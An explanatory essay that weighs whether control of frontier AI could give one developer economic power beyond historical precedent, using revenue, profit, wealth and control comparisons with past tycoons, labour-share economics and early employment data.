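# Could control of advanced AI concentrate economic power beyond historical precedent?

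## The claim, its four premises and the terms needed to test it

Control of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could let one company, or a few, set terms for the rest of the economy. These companies would be frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the best level yet reached. Some executives, investors and economists expect one of them to become more powerful than any company in history. Others expect competition, freely downloadable models or governments to prevent this. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use words such as "power", "size" and "profit" loosely.

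### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei had reportedly said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some ..." Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI*.’, reports that Anthropic's head of communications called the story "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, called the vision "hubristic" and wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". He also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that Anthropic could easily meet and its rivals could not.

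Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called Baker's statement "completely false". Baker thanked him for setting the record straight. But he added, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard a version of the remark and believed it. Amodei then published a long post about regulation and public trust, and Sacks pointed out that it did not directly address the alleged remark.

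All four men had something at stake. Baker manages money at Atreides Management, an investment firm, and complained on the same podcast that public hostility to AI was making business difficult for the industry. Sacks is a venture capitalist who had argued against AI regulation while in government, so a story about a company using regulation to win a monopoly suited a position he already held. Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and applied to do so in October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Their interest is mixed, because the prospect of dominance raises the price investors will pay but also attracts regulators.

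It is unclear whether Amodei ever made the remark. The evidence that he did is hearsay from people Baker did not name, and the two employees who denied it cannot have heard every conversation. This matters little, because who made a forecast does not affect whether it is true. Amodei's public position is milder. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he thinks AI's structure tends to concentrate power. He distinguishes this tendency from a future with only one or a few companies.

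The claim worth testing is that a single developer could gain more economic power than any company has held before. Hardly anyone defends the literal version of the alleged remark, which describes an economy in which one developer's systems do the work of every other firm so cheaply that no other firm survives. For that to happen, the developer would have to stop selling its best models to other businesses, or sell them on terms that left those businesses nothing.

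### How developers make and sell a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or software. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve, then trains it further on tasks with feedback. This takes months and a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training costs the same whether the finished model has ten customers or a hundred million, so economists would call it a fixed cost.

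Each request to the model costs money because it uses chips and electricity for as long as the model works on it. Developers measure that work in tokens, fragments of text that are mostly shorter than a word. Customers pay by the token or through a subscription. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, most of it from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts businesses' share of the company's revenue at roughly 80%.

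If training costs F, each unit of use costs c, and the developer sells q units, the average cost of a unit is F/q + c. Suppose training costs $3 billion and each unit is a million tokens, which cost $2 to produce. A developer that sells one billion units has an average cost of $5, so at a price of $4 it loses $1 billion. If it sells ten billion units at the same price, its average cost falls to $2.30 and it makes a profit of $17 billion. Falling average cost is one ingredient of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more.

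In real accounts, the line between fixed costs and the cost of use is less clear. Models go out of date quickly, so developers have to pay the "fixed" cost repeatedly. Developers also contract for compute in advance, so part of the cost of use is fixed once they have signed. Anthropic, for example, went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of short-term computing contracts produced the loss. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute in future came to $895.4 billion.

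Those contracts exist because the model is only one layer of the business. The bottom layer is chipmakers such as Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft put the chips in data centres and rent them out. Developers train models on the rented machines, and application companies build products on the models, such as coding tools. Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) judges that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to grow to hundreds of billions to recoup that sum.

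Money can therefore pass through a developer without staying there. Press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The layers also overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains its own models and owns part of Anthropic. SpaceX rents a data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and owns both xAI, a rival developer, and Cursor, a rival coding tool. Signal/Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* notes that either side can end that lease on ninety days' notice. A competitor's parent company can therefore take away some of Anthropic's computing capacity within a quarter.

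The main American AI developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (Kimi). The Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several companies are releasing new models in quick succession. The July 2026 issue of programmer Simon Willison's newsletter covered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek, as well as "other model releases" (Willison, 2026).

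### Four terms, and four things people confuse

Economic power is the ability to set terms for others through what one owns, sells or can withhold. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) uses the phrase this way to describe Google and Facebook, whose control over algorithms let them shape the terms of digital advertising. Advertisers who disliked those terms had few alternatives.

Market power is a narrower term. A firm has it when it can keep prices above cost, or quality below what rivals would offer, without losing the market. Cost here has to include training. A developer that charges $4 for tokens that cost $2 to produce may only be recovering the $3 billion it spent on training. Its price is evidence of market power only if it stays well above full average cost and no rival undercuts it. Even when a firm's product is the best available, buyers can limit its pricing by choosing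 cheaper ones. Signal/Noise reports that Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens and 11.4% of the dollars in Anthropic purchases tracked by the payments company Ramp in July 2026, with most of the work going to cheaper models.

Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. An engineer who earns $2 million a year and would stay for $500,000 receives $1.5 million of rent. The same test applies to capital but is harder to apply. Investors will fund a venture that will probably fail only if they could earn a very high return, so some of what looks like rent after a success was needed to attract their investment.

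Value capture is the share of the value a technology creates that its owner keeps as profit. Suppose a law firm saves $100,000 by using a model, pays the developer $10,000 for it, and the developer spends $6,000 serving the firm. The developer captures $4,000, or 4%, and the law firm and its clients keep most of the rest. A technology can therefore transform an industry while earning its owner only a modest profit.

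With these terms it is possible to separate four things that arguments about AI companies tend to run together:

- **A large firm** has a lot of revenue, staff or assets. OpenAI in 2025 was large by its revenue of $13.07 billion, and it lost money.
- **A profitable firm** earns more than it spends, which may have nothing to do with what it can impose on anyone. Amazon had net income of $62.6 billion in one recent quarter, and $53.4 billion of it was non-operating gains, chiefly on its stake in Anthropic.
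- **A rich owner** has a claim on a firm's value but may have no say in it. Anthropic has a class of shares, held mainly by business partners, with the same economic rights as ordinary shares and almost no votes. A single share that belongs to the founders' company has the reverse: 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights at all.
- **A firm that can dictate terms** has something that others need and cannot get elsewhere in time. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service as far as Sevastopol, an episode that Tech Policy Press' *Tech Oligarchy Imperils Democratic Information Flows* treats as a private veto over a country's defence.

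Only the last of these is economic power. The others can lead to it, and how often they do is an empirical matter.

### The four premises

The argument that one developer could gain unprecedented economic power rests on four premises:

1. AI earns a very large share of all income.
2. AI's suppliers keep much of that income.
3. One supplier dominates.
4. Nobody can overrule that supplier.

The quantities in the first three premises multiply. If *a* is the share of all income that goes to AI, *k* is the fraction of it that suppliers keep as profit, and *d* is the leading supplier's share of that profit, the leader's profit is *a* × *k* × *d* of all income. With illustrative values of 40%, 50% and 75%, the leader receives 15% of all income. If *k* is 5% instead, the leader receives 1.5%. It would still be an enormous company, but it would not control the rest of the economy.

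The strong conclusion therefore needs every premise. Without the first, a developer might dominate its own industry while most income came from elsewhere. The second can fail even if AI does most of the world's paid work, because competition could push the price of that work down towards the cost of running the models, and buyers would get the gain. Suppliers include chip makers and cloud companies, so the dominant supplier need not be a developer. If the fourth fails, a company could be richer than any before it, but a government could still tax it, break it up or give it orders.

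As of 2026 the American government can clearly do the last of these. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. But the "nobody" in the fourth premise has to be assessed separately for each country, because the British government may be unable to overrule a supplier that the American government can. Kahn reported that the British government responded to the restriction by studying what Britain would lose without access to frontier models. Companies may also have internal checks. A trust whose members have no financial stake is meant to elect most of Anthropic's directors, although Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

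The four premises are not independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities would be a mistake. A supplier without rivals can charge more, so the second premise is more likely if the third is true. A government able to overrule a supplier could also tax its profits or cap its prices, so the second premise could be less likely if the fourth is false.

Power does not require a large income. Starlink earned a negligible share of world income when Musk refused the Ukrainian request. A more limited danger would therefore remain even if the first two premises were false: a developer whose model others could not replace might coerce them by threatening to withdraw it. This danger requires only the third and fourth premises, at least for as long as replacement is impossible. The claim Baker attributed to Amodei is about a company that absorbs the economy, so the two claims need different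 evidence.

Finally, if only the third premise fails, several suppliers might share the market. With five of equal size, each would receive 4% of all income in the example above, and together they would receive 20%. Customers who disliked one supplier's terms could go to another, so no single company could dictate to everyone. The owners of the five would still be rich on an unprecedented scale, and workers whom AI had replaced would have no claim on that income unless they held shares or a government taxed it. The suppliers might also act together where their interests coincided, for instance by lobbying against such a tax. Competition among developers could therefore prevent any one company from ruling the economy and still leave a very large part of all income with a small class of owners.

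## What would count as beyond historical precedent

Dollars are a poor unit for comparing an AI developer with Standard Oil or the East India Company, because they don't mean the same thing in both periods, even after adjusting for consumer prices. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was worth $900 million in 1913. That is only $30.4 billion in today's money, according to MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026). His fortune was also 2.3% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced that year, and the same share of GDP today is about $742 billion. The GDP-based figure is the better guide to Rockefeller's power, because what a rich person can buy depends on how much everyone else has.

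### What each yardstick misses

The most common measure is a personal fortune divided by GDP. This compares a stock (an amount held at one moment) with a flow (an amount produced over a year), so Rockefeller's 2.3% does not mean that he owned 2.3% of the United States. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* concedes the mismatch but considers the ratio a reasonable benchmark for extreme wealth. The ratio can also change quickly. Elon Musk's fortune peaked at $1.32 trillion in June 2026, fell below $700 billion in August and was back at $1.02 trillion in October. As a share of GDP, it roughly halved and then rose by about half within four months, while Musk continued to run the same companies.

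Market value, the price of a share times the number of shares, has the same weakness, because it is a forecast of profits. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the company was worth $2.01 trillion just before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its customers depended on it just as much after the fall.

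Revenue is steadier, but dividing it by GDP overstates a company's share of output. GDP is the sum of value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. Suppose an application company sells a coding tool for $100. It pays $60 of that to a model developer, which pays $45 to a cloud company, which pays $25 to a chipmaker that buys nothing from anyone. The four revenues add up to $230, although customers bought only $100 of software. Value added is $40 for the application company, $15 for the developer, $20 for the cloud company and $25 for the chipmaker, for a total of $100. The developer's revenue equals 60% of output in this example, but its value added is only 15%.

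The overstatement is worst for companies that pay most of their revenue to suppliers, such as supermarkets and AI developers that rent their computers. Dividing a company's worldwide revenue by one country's GDP adds a second error if the company sells abroad. Value added would be the best measure of size. Few companies publish it, but outsiders can approximate it by adding wages, operating profit and depreciation.

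Profit comes closest to what owners keep, but net profit can mislead because, unlike operating profit, it includes accounting adjustments tied to a company's financing. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of that loss, $94 billion was such an adjustment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, traces most of the third-quarter loss to convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the lenders' claim, and the company records the increase as a loss. Anthropic therefore reported bigger losses partly because investors valued it more highly.

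Employment is a poor measure of the economic power that control of advanced AI could bring. It counts the people who depend on a company for their wages, and a company whose models did the work of ten million people might employ only a few thousand.

The last measure is control, which includes both how firmly a person controls a company and how much the company can impose on everyone else. The second depends on the company's market share and on how long customers would need to replace it. Neither can be reduced to a single number, but both matter more to economic power, meaning the ability to set terms for others, than anything in the company's accounts.

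### Tycoons then and now

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* combines several of these yardsticks. The 2026 study covers 150 years of American history and 11 waves of new technology, including railways, cars and the internet. For each wave, it picks the five people most responsible for controlling and spreading the technology. It scores them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, on their personal wealth, and on a subjective judgement of how much control they had over those companies. To make the periods comparable, it scales the figures by GDP, population or another benchmark.

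Henry Ford ranks first. His fortune was well over 1% of GDP. Rockefeller's was larger, at about 1.5%, but Ford employed far more people, about 0.15% of all Americans in 1925. After he bought out the minority shareholders in 1919, his family owned the whole company. Jeff Bezos of Amazon is fourth. Musk is eighth, mainly because of cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is eleventh because of social media. The three men whose power rests most directly on AI are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google. All three are in the bottom half because their organisations employ few people and none of them controls his company as Ford did.

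This is reasonable evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the future, because the study compares the peaks of finished careers with the early years of unfinished ones, as The Economist acknowledges. The study also counts employment in a tycoon's favour. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, the head of the company responsible would score lower on that measure because of the same change that made him powerful.

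In his essay, Amodei gives a different figure for Rockefeller's fortune, about 2% of GDP, which he equates to $600 billion today. He notes that Musk, with roughly $700 billion in January 2026, had already passed it. He concludes that the concentration of wealth was already unprecedented before most of AI's economic effect had occurred.

The three estimates of Rockefeller's share (1.5%, 2% and 2.3%) probably differ because they use figures from different years. MarketWatch divides his 1913 fortune of $900 million, a figure from his biographer Ron Chernow, by that year's GDP of $39.5 billion to get 2.3%. Forbes put his fortune at $1.2 billion in 1918, but wartime inflation had pushed GDP up to about $76 billion, so his share was smaller, at 1.6%. The Economist consulted Forbes' figures, so its lower estimate may come from them.

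Amodei's comparison depends on this choice. His arithmetic implies a GDP of about $30 trillion, so Musk's $700 billion was 2.3% of GDP. That put Musk clearly ahead of Rockefeller if Rockefeller's share was 1.5%, somewhat ahead if it was 2%, and level with him if it was 2.3%. By October 2026 Musk's share was 3.1%, above all three estimates for Rockefeller.

In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) compares the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, using a larger modern group because the population more than tripled in between. The modern group's wealth is much larger relative to both GDP and total wealth. Using fifteen people is right for measuring how much a fixed fraction of the population owns. It is less suitable for judging how much power a handful of individuals can have, because it adds ten extra fortunes to the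 modern side.

A year earlier, in July 2025, he had been more cautious. Krugman (2025) wrote that the biggest Gilded Age fortunes, adjusted for inflation, were probably larger than today's, and that Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk. He also thought that the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans held about the same share of national wealth as around 1900. The claim about Rockefeller does not hold if fortunes are adjusted for consumer prices, because his would be $30.4 billion, a small fraction of Musk's. It was right as a comparison of shares of GDP when Krugman made it. Musk had $342 billion in April 2025, a little over 1% of GDP, and his fortune then tripled in eighteen months.

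Krugman also explains that all such figures are rough, because a survey of 10,000 people might reach only one member of the richest 0.01%, and because some of the very rich hide assets in tax havens.

On most estimates, Elon Musk has broken the record for personal wealth, and no AI developer held a dominant position at the time. Musk owns an AI developer through SpaceX, but investors have valued his holdings mainly for their other businesses. A new record fortune, even one made in AI, would be weak evidence that a single company could dictate terms to the rest of the economy.

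### Companies then and now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as two months before and 20% less than it had hoped for. The two figures are calculated somewhat differently, since Anthropic's is a reported quarter multiplied by four, while OpenAI adds a projection of customers' future use to its subscription income. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million.

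Investors still value both companies at more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it first sought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a much lower value for Anthropic than ABC News, which reports $1.75 trillion at the same day's closing price. The lower figure probably leaves out shares that employees and lenders could still claim. At the closing price of $97.17, $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. That matches the "fully diluted" value, which includes those unclaimed shares, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

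The table below compares these companies with some of the largest of the past. For the oldest companies, the figures are rounded ones commonly given in business histories. The 2026 percentages are based on American GDP of $32.56 trillion.

| Measure | Company and date | Amount | Relative size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | US Steel, 1901 (face value of shares and bonds) | $1.4 billion | 6% of US GDP | Business histories |
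| Value | Apple, November 2026 | $5.1 trillion | 16% of US GDP | ABC News |
| Value | Nvidia, November 2026 | $3.6 trillion | 11% of US GDP | ABC News |
| Value | Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 5% of US GDP | ABC News |
| Value | OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 4% of US GDP | Reuters |
| Revenue | General Motors, 1955 | $12.4 billion | 2.9% of US GDP | Business histories |
| Revenue | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.2% of US GDP | Nolan |
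| Revenue | OpenAI, November 2026, annualised | $50 billion | 0.15% of US GDP | Landymore |
| Employment | Ford, 1925 | about 170,000 | 0.15% of Americans | The Economist |
| Employment | AT&T, early 1980s | about 1 million | 0.4% of Americans | Business histories |
| Employment | Amazon, 2026 | over 1 million | 0.3% of Americans | The Economist |
| Control | Standard Oil, about 1880 | about 90% of US oil refining | | Business histories |
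| Control | English East India Company, early 1800s | about 200,000 soldiers | | Business histories |

Market value is a poor test of whether economic power exceeds historical precedent. Relative to the size of the economy, Apple is worth more than twice as much as US Steel was when the banker J. P. Morgan formed it, and Anthropic is roughly level with US Steel by the same measure. By this test, Apple would already have more economic power than any industrial company ever had, yet hardly anyone believes that it can dictate terms to banks, hospitals and steelworks.

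The AI developers are still small by revenue. General Motors' share of GDP in 1955 was about fourteen times Anthropic's today, and matching it would now take about $950 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and seven more quarters at that pace would bring it to that level. But its growth had been 144% in the quarter before, and OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. These companies are young and their market changes every few months, so a two-year extrapolation is very unreliable and could be too high or too low.

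Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its revenue. They total $895.4 billion, or 2.7% of a year's GDP, although the company will pay them over many years. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than its current annual revenue. Commitments of this size give a developer some influence over its suppliers, but they also leave it exposed if sales disappoint. Anthropic's prices also do not suggest that it can dictate terms to customers. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

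The rows on control describe power that would hardly show in the accounts. Standard Oil refined nearly all of the country's oil, so customers who needed kerosene had few other suppliers. It could set terms in that market, but most of the economy had nothing to do with it. Morgan's power was wider. The Economist recounts that he personally did the job of a central bank during the financial crisis of 1907, because the United States did not have one. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly to avoid depending on one financier again.

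### Three trillion dollars of revenue

Amodei's essay also considers a future with much more capable AI. He thinks AI companies, semiconductor companies and perhaps application companies could plausibly generate about $3 trillion in revenue a year. They would then be worth about $30 trillion, and some of their owners would have fortunes "well into the trillions".

The revenue figure comes from a short calculation in a footnote. Labour worldwide costs about $60 trillion a year. A company that did a quarter of that work would replace labour costing $15 trillion, and if it charged 20% of what people cost, it would take in $3 trillion:

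$60 trillion × 25% × 20% = $3 trillion

The "25% market share" in this calculation is a share of all human labour, not only of the labour that AI replaces. The company would need a quarter of the AI market if AI did all of the world's work, half of the market if AI did half of the work, and the whole market if AI did a quarter. The calculation also leaves out the growth in demand that Amodei expects at the lower price, which would raise the total.

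The footnote is about a single company, while the essay spreads the $3 trillion over three industries. One company with $3 trillion in revenue would equal 9% of American GDP, more than three times General Motors' share in 1955. If developers instead received a third of the total and the leading developer received half of that, its revenue would be $500 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, which is below General Motors' record share.

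Whether Amodei's total of $30 trillion in company value would be unprecedented also depends on how many companies share it. A single company worth that much would be worth nearly six times as much as Apple. If ten companies shared it equally, each would be worth $3 trillion, less than Nvidia is now. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are already worth $6.6 trillion together, more than a fifth of Amodei's total.

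A value of $30 trillion also requires very high profits. If investors pay 20 times annual profit for these companies, the companies must earn $1.5 trillion, half of their $3 trillion in revenue. But combined revenue across the three industries can count the same dollar more than once, in the accounts of an application company, a developer and a chipmaker. In the earlier example, $100 of sales to final customers produced $230 of combined revenue. At that ratio, only $1.3 trillion of the $3 trillion would come from final customers, which is less than the required profit. The scenario is possible if the companies sell mostly to final customers, or if investors expect enough growth to pay far more than 20 times profit. Amodei does have fast growth in mind, with GDP rising by 10–20% a year.

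A group of industries could receive $3 trillion if AI replaces a large part of human labour, but this estimate is not evidence that one company would receive it.

### Two thresholds

A claim about unprecedented economic power needs one threshold for income and another for control, since a company could pass either without the other.

For income, a company would be beyond precedent if its operating profit exceeded 2% of American GDP, currently about $650 billion a year, for several years in a row. General Motors' profit after tax in 1955 was about 0.3% of GDP. The threshold is far higher so that accounting differences, or a few very good years for a chipmaker, would not determine whether a company passes it. Operating profit excludes gains on shares in other companies and avoids the double counting that makes revenue misleading. The 2% figure is a judgement, but a 1% threshold would give the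 same result for every AI developer today.

The precedent for control is Standard Oil, which dominated one product in one country. A developer would go beyond it if businesses in most industries could not replace its models within a year without serious losses, and if no government could force it to keep supplying those businesses on acceptable terms. The one-year limit is also a judgement, but it should be long enough to exclude a developer that leads only until its rivals' next release.

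The strong claim, that one developer could have more economic power than any company before it, requires a developer to pass both thresholds.

The comparison leaves out the East India Company, which taxed and governed much of India with its own army. An AI developer would have to rule people by force to match that, and forecasts of its revenue are not evidence either way on whether it could. Even the East India Company was subject to the British government, which took over its territories in 1858 after a rebellion in India.

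## How much AI could earn if it replaces labour

Suppliers of AI that can do the work of employees compete for the money that every industry spends on wages, the largest cost in a modern economy. Railways and electricity companies could earn at most what their customers spent on transport or power. The first premise, that AI earns a very large share of all income, is therefore more plausible than the same claim would have been about any single network.

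Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part of that income that workers receive, including benefits such as health insurance. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

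The other 50.4% includes taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, as well as income from capital. Measures that treat those taxes and earnings differently give labour a larger share. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put labour's average share of income in American private business at 65% between 1950 and 2023, and capital's at 35%.

### Replacing $3.2 trillion of wages

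With GDP at $32.56 trillion, 49.6% comes to about $16 trillion a year. Suppose AI takes over tasks for which employers now pay a fifth of that, and its suppliers sell the work at a tenth of the old price:

$16 trillion × 20% × 10% = $320 billion

The suppliers receive 1% of GDP, a tenth of the wages they displace. The difference of almost $2.9 trillion goes to employers as profit or, if they have to compete, to their customers as lower prices.

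The price matters as much as the amount of work. If suppliers could charge half the old price, the same tasks would bring in $1.6 trillion, or 5% of GDP. They would earn the same amount by doing every job in the country at a tenth of the old price. To earn 40% of all income, the figure used earlier to illustrate the first premise, AI would have to do every job at about 80% of what people now cost. Suppliers could keep prices that high only if they hardly competed with one another.

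This arithmetic keeps the amount of work fixed, which is unrealistic. A company that pays lawyers to review its largest contracts might have AI review all of them. If customers bought ten times as much of the work at a tenth of the price, suppliers would take in the full $3.2 trillion. Whether AI earns a large share of income therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the price falls.

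### The case for a very large share

In most past automation, machines took over part of a job and people did more of the rest. In Amodei's example of farming, when machines do 90% of the work, a farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages rise. Farm employment collapsed only after machines could do nearly everything, and people then moved to factories and offices.

Amodei would bet against a repetition because he regards AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". A model that matches people's general abilities could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. Work that AI still does poorly may not stay with people for long, since developers look for weaknesses in each model and train the next one on them. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His company sells AI, so he has reason to be optimistic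 about its abilities, but he is also well placed to know how quickly developers fix weaknesses.

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, concluding that if machines can do all work, the share of income that goes to the machines' owners will approach 100%.

The argument turns on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This is the percentage by which firms increase the amount of capital they use per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is below 1, the extra quantity does not make up for the lower price, and capital's share of income falls. Above 1, capital's share rises. Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and its cost relative to labour falls to a tenth:

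| Elasticity | Capital per worker | Capital's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 15% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 35% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 84% |

Most past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is a poor substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Each owner can gain by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises in percentage terms, and their combined income shrinks.

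They accept this account of the past but expect it to stop applying. The elasticity was low because machines needed people, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that can build, operate and repair other robots stay useful as their number grows. The historical estimates can't rule this out, because they all come from economies in which people still did much of the work.

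The argument allows for some human jobs to remain. For example, people may still pay to watch human athletes and musicians. It is enough that buyers see the machine version of each product as a close substitute for the human one, so that they don't move most of their spending to the human version as machine products become plentiful. The essay contains no claim about when this will happen.

### The tasks that stay human

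Jones and Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford, explain why AI might earn little until then. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. A machine can replace a person completely within a task, but more of one task is a poor substitute for another. The tasks that hold back the total are "weak links". With two tasks, output Y depends on the amounts Y₁ and Y₂ of each:

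Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. With one unit of each task, output is 0.5, and each task earns half the income.

If machines now do ten times as much of the first task while people do the same amount of the second as before, output rises by 82%, to 0.91, but the first task's share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Even an unlimited amount of the first task would only double the original output, and almost all income would go to the people doing the second.

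Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which makes the bottleneck tighter. They support this with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

Computers are the best real example. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although businesses have vastly more computing power. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay by Jones alone, adds that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The falling share is good evidence that a technology can spread everywhere while its owners receive a smaller share of income,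 but it is weaker evidence about AI because 1990s computers could not take over their users' tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. These dates are very uncertain. The economists estimated how many tasks machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

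Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the remaining tasks too. If machines do both tasks in the example above, no human worker is left to collect the income. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone. Whether that takes years or many decades is still disputed. As Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, this dispute is largely why the two camps make such different forecasts from the same theory.

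Both sides may be right about different periods. AI's share of income could stay small, or even fall as prices drop, while a few essential tasks still require people, and then rise steeply once machines can do those too. If so, a small share today would be poor evidence of its eventual share. But a model that can do 95% of office work might not earn much if the other 5% remained the bottleneck.

Amodei considers whether physical work and work that benefits from a human touch might remain for people. He expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them. He also notes that many people already prefer discussing personal problems with a chatbot to seeing a therapist. He is less sure that AI will take over work that relies on human contact than physical work, but he doubts that such work could provide jobs for nearly everyone.

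Some economists reply that comparative advantage would keep people in work: even if AI is better at everything, it is more efficient to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. This is a stronger argument about employment than about income. As Amodei points out, wages could be very low even if people could still do useful work. Everyone could have a job while labour's share of income was close to zero.

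Slow adoption is a more practical obstacle. According to Statistics Canada figures in HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 53.8% of workers such as doctors and engineers, whose jobs AI could affect heavily but mostly by assisting them, use generative AI. In jobs with little exposure to AI, such as the skilled trades, 14.2% do. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says this will only delay the change, because start-ups will either help them adopt it or take their customers. He seems right about the eventual use of AI, but the delay could still reduce what suppliers earn, since it gives rivals time to catch up and cut prices before most customers have bought anything.

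### Employment so far

The most detailed evidence that AI is already replacing workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of firms that use the payroll company ADP. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

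Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

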